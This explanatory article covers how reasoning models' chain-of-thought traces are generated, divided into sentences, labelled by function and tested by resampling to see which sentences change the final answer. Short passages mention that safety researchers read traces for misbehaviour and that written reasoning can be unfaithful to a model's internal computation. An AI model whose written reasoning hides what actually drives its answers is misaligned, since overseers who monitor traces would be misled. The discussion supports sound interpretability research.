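# The anatomy of AI reasoning traces: what the sentences and steps do

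## What is a reasoning trace, and why take it apart?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning before it answers. This written reasoning is the reasoning trace, which many papers call the chain of thought. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a trace is usually between a few hundred and tens of thousands of tokens long, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Most traces read like someone working on paper. The model restates the question, tries a method, calculates, sometimes switches to another method, and often checks a result it has already written.

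Researchers divide reasoning traces into steps because a whole trace is hard to judge. When a correct answer follows four thousand tokens, a reader can't tell which of them contributed to it. Some sentences may determine the answer, others may only repeat it, and a few may lead away from it. The distinction also matters in practice because every token takes computing time and customers pay for the reasoning as well as the reply. Safety researchers read traces for signs of misbehaviour, and to do this reliably they need to understand how a written step relates to what the model finally does.

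### From tokens to traces

A language model produces text in a loop, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes step by step. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software then selects one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The same loop produces the trace and then the answer, usually with a marker between them. Each token of the trace is therefore input to everything generated after it, which is how a written step can affect the answer.

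*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one turn of the loop with a toy vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the model gives "cat" a score of 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. Raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total turns the scores into probabilities: 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. A setting called temperature divides the scores before this happens. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "cat" rises to 0.86, and at 2 it falls to 0.50. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46, which do not follow from its own formula.)

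*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains that at a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token. At any higher temperature it draws the token at random, so the same prompt gives different traces on different runs. One early draw can change much of the trace. If the model writes "list" on one run and "factor" on another, the rest of each trace continues from that word.

A temperature of zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely token, would make runs easier to repeat, but it works badly for long traces. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 models appear in much of this research, found that it made long outputs more repetitive and made scores vary widely between versions of a model. DeepSeek instead tests its models at a temperature of 0.6, with another setting that excludes the least likely tokens, and averages over many attempts at each question. A single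 trace is therefore one of many that the model could have produced. Researchers call one complete sample of reasoning and answer a rollout, and a claim about how a model behaves on a question needs many rollouts to support it.

### Where the long traces came from

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning, a method that makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. The questions came from mathematics, programming and logic, where a program can check the result. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places, but the reasoning itself was not graded.

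For each question, the model wrote 16 outputs. The training algorithm scored each output by taking its reward, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 outputs are correct. Each correct output then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the correct outputs more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Every sentence in an output gets the same credit, whether or not it helped find the answer. This is a reason to expect some unhelpful sentences in traces, but it doesn't show how many there are.

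During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. DeepSeek also counted uses of ten words that suggest second thoughts, among them "wait", "mistake", "however" and "check", and the total rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared now and then between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment" and treats it as a new kind of reasoning that emerged without anyone teaching it.

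The word counts are weaker evidence than that phrase suggests. Longer responses contain more of most words, so length explains part of the rise. The company also doubled the maximum output length at step 8,200, close to the point where the use of "wait" rose sharply. And the habit may not have been new. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work suggesting that base models already have internal patterns for backtracking, which means abandoning a line of reasoning to return to an earlier point or try another approach. On that view, training mostly teaches a model when to use an ability it already had.

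DeepSeek built R1 after R1-Zero, whose traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The developers first trained R1 on thousands of examples written in a conversational style, and later added a reward for keeping to one language. So the chatty, readable voice of an R1 trace is partly the developers' choice. Even so, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) finds that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the places where the model reconsiders what it has written.

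### A ten-sentence example

Real traces are too long to print, so here is a short constructed one. The question is "How many positive divisors has 360?"

- S1: The question asks how many positive whole numbers divide 360.
- S2: I can list the divisors in pairs that multiply to 360.
- S3: The list begins 1 × 360, 2 × 180, 3 × 120.
- S4: This is slow, so I'll use the prime factors instead.
- S5: 360 = 2³·3²·5.
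- S6: Adding one to each exponent and multiplying gives 4·3·2 = 24.
- S7: Wait, let me check the factorisation.
- S8: 8·9·5 = 360, so it holds.
- S9: Counting the pairs also works: there are 12 pairs, so again 24.
- S10: The answer is 24.

The rule in S6 works because a divisor of 360 can contain the factor 2 zero to three times (four choices), the factor 3 zero to two times (three choices), and the factor 5 zero times or once (two choices).

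This short trace has most of the parts that researchers look for. S2 and S3 pursue one approach, and S4 drops it for another. Researchers call a run of steps that follows a single approach a "thought". The number 24 first appears in S6, as a candidate answer. S7 to S9 are verification, which means they check a result that the model has already written. The answer does not change after S6, but it is hard to say whether the last four sentences are wasted, because a check that finds nothing wrong on this run might have caught a slip on another. The value of S4 is also hard to judge, because it computes nothing, but without it the model might have kept listing pairs and lost count.

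### Why the sentence is a useful unit

A study could divide a trace into smaller or larger units than this. Single tokens are too small to carry a step of reasoning. The "3" in S5, for example, means nothing without the factorisation around it. Paragraphs are too large because they can combine several steps. If S4, S5 and S6 formed one paragraph, an experiment could show that the paragraph mattered but not whether that was due to the change of plan, the factorisation or the multiplication.

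*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) argues for dividing traces into sentences. Sentences are more coherent than tokens, often coincide with the steps a language model picks out when asked to divide a trace, and are less likely than paragraphs to run several steps together. The traces in that study averaged about 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so testing every sentence with a hundred rollouts takes much less compute than testing every token that way. However, one sentence can hold both a plan and a calculation, and other studies divide traces into clauses, lines or paragraphs.

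### Measuring a change in the answer

Because a model's answer varies from run to run, a sentence can shift the probability of each answer but seldom switches the answer from wrong to right. In one problem that Bogdan and colleagues studied, the task is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits gives 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero does not count.

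Suppose, with invented numbers, that rollouts starting just before a certain sentence end in "20" with probability 0.7 and in "19" with probability 0.3, and that rollouts starting just after it end in "20" with probability 0.2 and in "19" with 0.8. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each answer, divide the first probability by the second, take the natural logarithm, and multiply by the first probability. Then add up the results:

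0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) ≈ 0.88 − 0.29 ≈ 0.58

Divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero, and a slight shift from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.65 and 0.35 gives a divergence of only about 0.006 nats.

The measure doesn't account for correctness. If the sentence had instead moved the model from mostly "19" to mostly "20", it would have made the answers worse, but the divergence would be 0.53, nearly as large. The two values differ because the measure depends on the order of the two distributions. If an answer appears before the sentence but never after it, the formula divides by zero, so anyone working from a limited number of rollouts needs a rule for answers that happened not to occur.

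### The questions and the models

The studies take most of their questions from a few public test sets.

- MATH is a collection of competition mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty; MATH-500 is a selection of 500 of them.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students in which every answer is a number.
- GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at the level of a doctorate.

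A program can mark all of these, which matters when one experiment produces thousands of rollouts. They are no longer hard. By January 2025, R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. A question that the model always gets right is nearly useless for this kind of research, because the answers never change. Bogdan and colleagues therefore tried a model ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems and kept ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each, 20 in all. Selecting problems this way makes the effects visible, but the results describe only problems at the edge of a model's ability. Easy questions may give quite different results.

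The choice of models is narrower still. To study a trace sentence by sentence, researchers need to read all of it. To resample it, which means cutting it at a chosen point and having the model continue from there many times, they also need to feed part of it back in. Open models such as R1 and its smaller relatives allow both, while the leading closed models allowed neither as of late 2026, according to their makers' documentation.

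Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but on the newest models summaries are off by default. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, and the switch to summaries came with Claude 4. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra and offers optional summaries. Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that customers pay for the full thoughts but receive only a summary. Google's *Pensando*, a Portuguese-language page that lists the Gemini 4 models, says thought summaries are available for Gemini 2.5 and everything newer. Its introduction says users can view the whole thinking process in Google's Agent Studio, but its later instructions say the panel shows summarised steps.

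A summary is no substitute for the full trace here, because its sentences are not the ones the model wrote. Outsiders also can't easily get around the problem by giving a model an altered version of its reasoning. Anthropic returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form, and its servers ignore any text a developer puts in place of an omitted trace. OpenAI's newest models discard stored reasoning if someone has edited the conversation before it. OpenAI does have an open model, gpt-oss, which gives full access to its reasoning, according to a user in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*. But nearly all the published evidence comes from open models, many of them small. The main model in *Thought Anchors* has 14 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1. The strongest models of late 2026 may divide their effort differently, and outside researchers cannot check whether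 they do.

### What the text leaves out

Even a complete trace may not match the computation inside the model. The model that Bogdan and colleagues studied passes its input through 48 layers of calculation to produce each token, and the trace shows none of this. They warn that researchers cannot rely on the written reasoning being faithful to the internal reasoning. Hu and colleagues use the word "unfaithful" when the two differ. DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero did nothing to prevent this because it depended only on the answer and the format.

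In the divisor example, the model might write "Wait, let me check the factorisation" when its answer could still change, or when it would answer 24 whatever the check showed. The sentence would look the same in both cases. A label such as "verification" therefore describes what the sentence appears to do, and finding out whether it does that requires an experiment on the model.

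## How is a trace divided into steps, and how is each step labelled?

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) counts each sentence as one step, but splits a sentence if two of its clauses do different jobs. In the paper's example, "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", the first clause gives a result and the second plans a check. Bogdan and colleagues would count that whole sentence as one step.

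Other methods follow the layout of the text. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) splits traces first at blank lines, then at line breaks, question marks and full stops. This produced 25,978 steps from 100 traces by a later version of R1, and 11,316 from 100 traces by gpt-oss on the same problems. The method is fast and needs no model, but splitting at every full stop also breaks up decimals such as 3.14. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two sizes of step: R1's own paragraphs and the sentences within them. Its 38 hand-labelled traces contain 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences.

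Another method divides a trace only where the reasoning changes direction. A program can start a new step at every "wait" or "alternatively". A language model can instead look for changes of approach, including those not marked by such words, and the text between two changes then counts as one thought.

The 360 example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the model left a blank line after S3, S6 and S9.

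| Where the cuts fall | Steps | How the example divides |
|---|---|---|
| Between clauses that do different jobs | 14 | S4 and S8 split in two, S9 in three |
| At the end of each sentence | 10 | S1 to S10 |
| At blank lines | 4 | S1–S3, S4–S6, S7–S9, S10 |
| At changes of approach | 3 | S1–S3, S4–S8, S9–S10 |
| At "wait", "however" or "alternatively" | 2 | S1–S6, S7–S10 |

The last rule misses S4, where the model changes its method without using any of the three words. The choice of rule also changes every percentage. Checking takes up S7 to S9, which is 30% of the sentences, 43% of the clauses and 25% of the paragraphs, so two studies could correctly report quite different amounts of checking in the same trace.

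Language models tend to tidy the text when they split a trace into steps. The prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the trace character for character. It also tells the model not to stop at the first final answer, since traces often continue after one. But it lets the model decide how long a step is, so another model given the same prompt could return a different number of steps.

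When Lee and colleagues asked a model to divide whole traces, some pieces didn't match the original text and some were more than 10,000 characters long. They now split each trace into paragraphs by rule, have the model divide those further, and use a program to realign the pieces with the original. In 95.6% of the places where human and machine divisions still differ, one side divided a stretch of text that the other left whole. The model made the finer division in about two-thirds of those cases.

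### The eight sentence functions

Bogdan and colleagues sort sentences into eight categories by function. The table shows each category's share of the sentences in their 20 traces and the category of each of the ten sentences in the example.

| Function | What the sentence does | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates or interprets the question | 2.4% | S1 |
| Plan generation | Chooses or announces what to do next | 15.5% | S2, S4 |
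| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, formula or detail without calculating | 20.1% | none |
| Active computation | Calculates or rearranges on the way to the answer | 32.7% | S3, S5, S6 |
| Uncertainty management | Voices confusion, re-evaluates or backtracks | 14.0% | none |
| Result consolidation | Gathers or summarises intermediate results | not stated | none |
| Self-checking | Checks or reconfirms earlier steps | not stated | S7, S8, S9 |
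| Final answer emission | States the final answer | 0.7% | S10 |

Result consolidation and self-checking together make up at most the remaining 14.6%. In an average trace of 144 sentences, about 47 are calculations and about 20 express doubt or backtrack.

The scheme builds on work by Venhoff and colleagues (2025), who looked for directions in a model's internal activity that make it plan or backtrack more. According to Bogdan and colleagues, that work distinguished sentences that bring in new information from sentences that deduce something from information already present. Two of the eight functions, fact retrieval and active computation, reflect the same distinction.

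GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the sentences, following instructions that are looser than the table. They allow several labels for one sentence and include a ninth label, "unknown", for sentences that fit no other. They count proposing an alternative plan as uncertainty management, so S4 could get that label as easily as plan generation. They also apply final answer emission to earlier sentences that contain the final answer, which would include S6. Only 0.7% of sentences got this label, about one per trace, so GPT-4o seems to have rarely applied it to earlier sentences.

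### Other sets of labels

*ReasoningFlow* counts eight labels for reasoning steps. Three are core types: Reasoning (deriving something new), Planning (stating what comes next) and Reflection (giving an opinion on earlier steps). The other five (Fact, Restatement, Assumption, Example and Conclusion) are special cases of Reasoning. The paper's table of labels also has a ninth row, Context, for text that the user supplies, such as the question or a retrieved document. Context isn't a type of reasoning step because the model doesn't write it.

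None of these labels means "checking". Bogdan and colleagues label S7, S8 and S9 as self-checking because all three belong to a check. Lee and colleagues label each step by what it does on its own, and record its role in a check through the links between steps. They do this because a single "self-checking" label would cover both calculations and plans to recheck them, and someone looking for errors in a trace can judge only the calculations as correct or incorrect.

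An older set of labels comes from research on people. In 1985 Alan Schoenfeld published a theory of how students solve mathematical problems, based on hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud. He divided their work into six kinds of episode: reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying. The scheme later gained a seventh, monitoring, for moments when solvers assess their own progress.

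Li, Zhang and colleagues applied the seven labels to R1's traces on questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. They found a problem they call "Plan during Verify". A model that is checking an answer may first plan how to check it and then calculate, so a single sentence can be both a plan and part of a check. They therefore label each paragraph General, Explore or Verify according to its main purpose, and give each sentence inside it one of the seven finer labels.

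Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, dropped the paragraph labels and added an eighth sentence label, Answer. They say they labelled only sentences for simplicity and scale, and they don't claim that sentences are the better unit. They used GPT-5 to label 410,991 sentences from 15 models.

They also weight each label by tokens, which makes the result depend less on where the trace is divided. In R1's traces, Implement takes 36% of the tokens, Analyze 31%, Verify 10% and Monitor only 1.5%. By contrast, Monitor accounts for 6% of the sentences that Li, Zhang and colleagues labelled by hand. Monitor sentences are typically short ("But wait, hold on."), which probably explains part of the gap, though the two studies also used different problems.

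Li, Xi and colleagues use only four labels. A Propose step introduces a new idea or path, a Deduce step develops the current one, a Verify step checks the reasoning, and a Backtrack step rejects a path and goes back. The next table gives plausible labels for the example under three schemes.

| Sentence | *ReasoningFlow* | Schoenfeld's labels plus Answer | Four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Restatement | Read | no good fit |
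| S2 | Planning | Plan | Propose |
| S3 | Reasoning | Implement | Deduce |
| S4 | Reflection, Planning | Plan | Propose or Backtrack |
| S5 | Reasoning | Implement | Deduce |
| S6 | Conclusion | Implement | Deduce |
| S7 | Planning | Monitor, Plan or Verify | Verify |
| S8 | Reasoning, Reflection | Verify | Verify |
| S9 | Planning, Reasoning, Conclusion | Verify | Verify or Propose |
| S10 | Conclusion | Answer | Deduce |

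The labels in one scheme don't correspond one-to-one with those in another. Schoenfeld's Analyze, for instance, covers recalling a theorem, deducing a relationship and introducing a symbol, which Bogdan and colleagues would divide between at least two functions. Two studies that report findings about "planning" may therefore be describing different sets of sentences.

Kargupta and colleagues (2025) draw on cognitive science more broadly for their taxonomy of mental operations, which Lee and colleagues summarise in three groups. Operations in the first group find a way through the problem by reasoning forward from known facts, reasoning backward from the goal, or backtracking. The second group is verification. Operations in the third change how the problem is represented, for example by spotting a pattern, drawing a general rule from cases or recasting the question. S4 would belong to the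 first and third groups, since it abandons a method and turns a question about divisors into one about exponents.

Lee and colleagues object that recasting is too broad a category. It includes both replacing "Which cellphone is better?" with a question about memory and rewriting an equation in an equivalent form. Only the first changes what is asked, so *ReasoningFlow* treats them differently. But the broad category is still useful to a psychologist, who may care more about whether the model found a new view of the problem than about whether the new version is logically equivalent.

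Similar labels now also guide the writing of traces. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model first produce a skeleton of tags and then write reasoning to fit it. The eight tags are planning, retrieval, inference, evaluation, summary, backtrack, reflection and branch. A trace made this way would be easy to label, but its structure would be little evidence of how models reason without a skeleton.

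### Rules for the hard boundaries

Verification and backtracking are easy to confuse because one often follows the other. The prompt that Pardinas and colleagues wrote for GPT-5.4 counts testing a candidate as verification, even when the test fails. Backtracking requires the model to acknowledge that something went wrong and then change direction. If the model had found in S8 that the factors multiply to 720, S8 would still be verification, and a following "That's wrong, so I'll factorise again" would be backtracking.

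This rule doesn't settle how to label S4, where the model stops listing pairs because the method is slow, although nothing in the list is wrong. A labeller who requires an error for backtracking would label S4 as planning, while one who requires only an abandoned approach would label it as backtracking. Counts of backtracking will therefore differ between studies, and the model may produce many such sentences on problems with several workable methods.

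Li, Xi and colleagues wrote a "Pivot vs. Progress" test to separate Propose from Deduce. A step that carries out or unpacks the previous one is progress and is labelled Deduce, while a step that turns to a new angle is a pivot and is labelled Propose. They found that even strong models sometimes labelled the previous step instead of the current one, and added a rule against this.

Their test lists telltale words in two groups, with "Thus" and "So" in one and "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" in the other. This makes the labels more consistent but also makes them depend on style. One example sentence suggests a point at x = 0 and immediately rejects it. It begins with "Perhaps" and is labelled Propose, although it also contains a deduction. In their sample, 33.3% of R1's steps are Propose, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss. R1 may well branch more often, but some of that difference could come from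 how often it uses the word "perhaps".

Planning and inference are hard to separate because a single sentence can both choose a method and justify it. For example, one *ReasoningFlow* annotator labelled a sentence beginning "Given that Z is the midpoint, we can use the midpoint formula" as Reasoning, and another labelled it Planning. Pardinas and colleagues use a stricter test for their label "subgoal setting", which applies only when the model writes down an intermediate target before working on it. If the model calculates an intermediate value without first writing it down as a target, they label the step "forward reasoning".

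*ReasoningFlow* also has a rule for separating recalled facts from inferences. A Fact may not use anything from the question or from earlier steps. "2 to the power of 10 is 1024" is a Fact when the model recalls it from memory. S5 looks similar, but it counts as Reasoning because it factorises the number in the question.

A labelling rule can also include a judgement of a step's value. Pardinas and colleagues label steps that add nothing "non-productive". After labelling a trace, GPT-5.4 must go back and relabel as non-productive any step whose claim has already appeared, even if the step looks like a check or a final answer. Read literally, this rule would relabel S8, S9 and S10, because S5 has already given the factorisation and S6 the number 24. Checks would then count as non-productive when they confirm an earlier result but not when they expose an error.

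They found that reinforcement learning cut non-productive steps from 21.4% to 14.2% of a model's traces. That drop may include fewer confirming checks as well as less repetition, and making fewer checks isn't clearly an improvement.

### How well labellers agree

*ReasoningFlow* provides the most detailed test of agreement. Two of its four annotators, all of them authors of the paper, labelled each of 31 traces without consulting each other. Lee and colleagues then calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often the annotators disagreed with how often they would disagree by chance:

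alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people label 100 steps as Reasoning or Planning and disagree on 10. If they use the two labels equally often, they would disagree on about half the steps by chance, so alpha is about 0.80. If 95% of all their labels are Reasoning, they would disagree on fewer than 10 steps by chance, so alpha falls slightly below zero. In this second case they still agree on 90 steps, but they never both label the same step Planning.

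The *ReasoningFlow* annotators reached agreement scores of 0.885 on step labels and 0.919 on edges, the labelled links between steps. Researchers usually treat scores above 0.8 as reliable. However, one author had already divided the traces into steps, and all the annotators used that division, so the scores don't measure agreement on where to divide a trace.

Lee and colleagues report automatic labelling mainly as an F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the machine's labels that match the human ones, and recall is the share of the human labels that the machine found:

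F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If people and a model each draw 100 edges in a trace and 65 of them match, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.65. The best models had F1 scores of 0.865 on steps and 0.646 on edges. These scores can't be compared directly with the human agreement figures, which are alpha values and on a different scale. The paper also reports alpha for the models, and the best results are 0.820 on steps and 0.677 on edges. Automatic step labels come close to human agreement, but automatic edges are much less reliable.

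The machines make some systematic mistakes. They tend to label facts, reflections and conclusions as plain Reasoning, and a wrong label on a step often leads to a wrong label on the edges around it. When a person reviewed 30 automatically labelled traces and corrected the errors, the scores rose to 0.909 and 0.869. This test is more lenient because an editor tends to accept a label that seems reasonable, and Lee and colleagues expect labelling from scratch to give lower scores.

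The Schoenfeld labels give similar results for steps. Li, Fan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with 7,067 sentences labelled by people. It matched them on 86.3%, with a kappa of 0.83. Kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Together the two figures imply that chance would produce about 20% agreement.

A labeller can agree with people on most sentences and still make large errors on the one label that a study measures. In the test by Li, Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 matched people on 80.5% of sentences. But it labelled 28.4% of the sentences as Verify, while people labelled only 20.3% that way, so a study that relied on its labels would overstate the amount of checking by 40%. About a third of its Verify labels were wrong by the human standard, mostly on sentences that people had called Analyze or Implement. These are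 probably calculations inside a check, the case that "Plan during Verify" covers.

Small samples hide errors in rare labels. Li, Xi and colleagues report 92.5% agreement between a language model and human experts on 200 steps. Verify and Backtrack together make up less than 5% of the steps in the traces they labelled, so a random sample of 200 would contain fewer than ten of them. The test supports the labels Propose and Deduce, but it provides very little evidence of how well the model recognises checking or backtracking.

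Written definitions seem to help a model label sentences more than examples do. With only a basic prompt, GPT-4.1 matched the human labels on 59.5% of the full set of hand-labelled sentences. Adding a few labelled examples raised this to 60.4%, and adding the annotators' guidebook instead raised it to 67.6%. With both, it reached 68.1%, well below the 80.5% it reached on the smaller test set. The score depends heavily on which sentences are used, which is a reason to distrust small differences between labellers.

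### Why counting "Wait" misleads

Counting words such as "wait" is a quick substitute for labelling, and DeepSeek used it to describe how R1-Zero changed during training. But "wait" can introduce many kinds of step. It opens a check in S7, a correction in "Wait, no", and new evidence in "Wait, water cannot be liquid at 1000 K". *ReasoningFlow* labels a step as Reflection only if the argument would still be complete without it, so a sentence that begins with "Wait" and then supplies a needed fact counts as part of the reasoning.

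A word count also misses behaviour that has no fixed vocabulary. In the 360 example, it finds S7 but misses the change of method in S4 and the second check in S9. Models also differ in the words they use. Li, Xi and colleagues looked for the words that were hardest for a model to predict while it learned from other models' traces. These included "Perhaps" and "Another" in R1's traces, and "Check", "Actually" and "Wait" in gpt-oss's. A word list that suits one of these models may undercount the same behaviour in the other.

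Labelling steps by keyword remains in use because other methods cost more. Lee and colleagues spent about $2,600 to label 1,260 traces, including the edges between steps, or roughly $2 per trace. Li, Xi and colleagues used 500,000 R1 traces for training, which would cost about a million dollars to label at that rate. They instead ranked the traces by the share of steps containing words such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "Alternatively", to find the ones that branch most. A rough measure can be good enough for this, because traces average more than 200 steps and one misread "Perhaps" hardly changes a trace's rank.

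## Which sentences change the final answer?

To learn whether a sentence affects the answer, researchers have to interfere with the trace and see what the model does next.

Interrupting the model takes the least compute of the ways to find which sentences change its final answer. The researcher cuts the trace after a sentence, adds a cue for the answer, and records the model's "forced answer", which it gives without further reasoning. A sentence counts as important if the forced answers just before and just after it differ. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) cuts traces at fixed percentages of their length, on models as large as the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss. It reads the probability of each multiple-choice option directly, so the model doesn't have to write an answer.

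In the 360 example, forced answers would probably be guesses until S6, where the model first works out 24. S6 would then get all the credit, even though S4, the switch to prime factors, led to it. Bogdan and colleagues use resampling to identify sentences like S4.

### Resampling, step by step

Resampling lets the model go on reasoning. For each sentence in a trace, the researchers:

1. cut the trace just after the sentence, have the model finish it 100 times, and count how often each final answer occurs;
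2. cut the trace just before the sentence and have the model finish it 100 times from there, so that each rollout begins with a new sentence in place of the old one;
3. discard the rollouts whose new sentence means much the same as the old one;
4. calculate the KL divergence between the answers that remain and the answers from the first step.

The third step needs a way to compare meanings. A small separate model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers, and sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for an exact match. Bogdan and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.8, the median similarity between their original sentences and the replacements, so overall about half the replacements count as different. The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

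importance(S) = KL( answers when a sentence with a different meaning replaces S ‖ answers when S stays )

Without the filter, the same calculation gives what they call resampling importance.

Take S4 again, and suppose that the model is prone to losing count when it lists pairs. With S4 in place, 90 of 100 rollouts end in 24 and 10 in 22. In the 100 rollouts that start just before S4, the model writes something equivalent 60 times ("Factorising would be quicker"), and 54 of those end in 24. The other 40 times it goes on listing, and only 20 of those end in 24. Over all 100 rollouts, then, 74% end in 24:

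0.74 × ln(0.74/0.90) + 0.26 × ln(0.26/0.10) ≈ −0.14 + 0.25 ≈ 0.10

With the filter, only the 40 different replacements count, and half of those end in 24:

0.50 × ln(0.50/0.90) + 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.10) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 ≈ 0.51

The filter makes S4 look five times as important, because the 60 near-copies had hidden most of its effect. Bogdan and colleagues write that the unfiltered score may overstate the importance of sentences that the model tends to write again. But when the near-copies lead to the same answers as the original, the score understates their importance, because the near-copies pull the two distributions together.

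For some sentences, though, the filter leaves fewer than ten replacements, which makes the score unreliable. Two sets of 100 rollouts from the same evenly split pair of answers will show a divergence of about 0.01 by chance. If one of the sets has only ten rollouts, the divergence from chance alone rises to about 0.055.

The method also takes a lot of computing. A trace of 144 sentences needs about 14,500 rollouts, even though the rollouts that start after one sentence are reused as the ones that start before the next. If each rollout averages 2,100 tokens, or half a trace, the total is about 30 million tokens, roughly 7,000 times the length of the original trace. Twenty such traces would take around 600 million tokens.

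### Why forced answers and resampling disagree

Bogdan and colleagues applied both methods to their 20 MATH traces, which came from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that DeepSeek trained on text from R1. Calculations look most important when judged by forced answers, but plans and expressions of doubt (a category that includes backtracking) score higher than calculations and recalled facts on counterfactual importance. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave similar results on the same questions.

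Both rankings can be right, because a forced answer depends on what the model has already worked out, while resampling depends on where the reasoning is heading. Once S5 has given the prime factors of 360, almost any continuation will multiply 4 by 3 by 2. A model that has to replace S6 therefore does the same calculation in other words, so S6 gets a low counterfactual importance even though the answer depends on that calculation. Conversely, S4 doesn't bring the model closer to an answer it could give immediately, but it determines which calculation comes next.

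The replacement sentences fit this explanation. When the model rewrote a plan or an expression of doubt, the meaning often changed, whereas a rewritten calculation more often kept the same meaning. So a low score for a calculation may mean only that the model would have done it anyway. The scores are therefore not a guide to which sentences can be deleted from a trace.

Position may also account for part of the ranking, because a late sentence usually has less left to change, whatever its function. Sentences that set up the problem come about a tenth of the way through on average and score fairly high. Checks fall mostly in the second half and score lower, and statements of the final answer come near the end and score lowest.

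### How many binary digits has 66666?

The clearest single case is a problem that asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, but 20 is tempting. In sentence 8 (counting from zero), the model multiplies five digits by four and gets 20. It raises the question of whether this always holds, answers yes, and repeats 20 in sentence 11. The share of rollouts that reach the right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12.

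In sentence 12, the model proposes to double-check and mentions that a leading zero might affect the count. Sentence 13 then begins, "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal". The share of correct rollouts rises sharply at this point, and sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance of any sentence in the trace.

The rest is mostly arithmetic. The model converts the number to 419,430 in decimal, which lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), and concludes in sentence 41 that it has 19 binary digits. It then points out the conflict with 20, repeats the whole conversion, and suggests in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count. It keeps reconsidering the answer for several more sentences, and the rollouts don't all end in 19 until after sentence 73.

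Bogdan and colleagues list five of the sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. In the two that led to a correct answer, the model proposed converting the number to decimal or converting it step by step. The three that led to a wrong answer include "The first digit is 6, which in binary is 0110". That sentence contains the fact that makes 20 wrong, but the rollout still failed. In this problem, proposing a second method that would produce a conflicting number helped more than stating the relevant fact, though five sentences are too few to support a general rule.

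Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 doesn't detect the turn at all, because the only answer in the trace so far is 20 and the calculation that will contradict it hasn't started.

### How one sentence affects a later one

The same rollouts can also link sentences to each other. Bogdan and colleagues take a later sentence from the original trace and look through each rollout for one that matches it, with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The effect of sentence i on sentence j is then a simple difference:

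effect(i → j) = share of rollouts with a match for j when i stays − share with a match when the model rewrites i

If 70 of 100 rollouts contain a match for a later sentence with sentence i in place, and 31 of 100 contain one without it, the effect of sentence i is +0.39. A link of this size appeared in a trace about a book with 488 numbered pages, which asks how many more 4s than 8s the page numbers contain. A plan to count the 4s in the units place made the model more likely to go on to write "Starting with the 4's."

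A sentence can also make a later one less likely. Once the model has added up its 4s and got 187, it is less likely, by 0.22, to recheck the hundreds place later.

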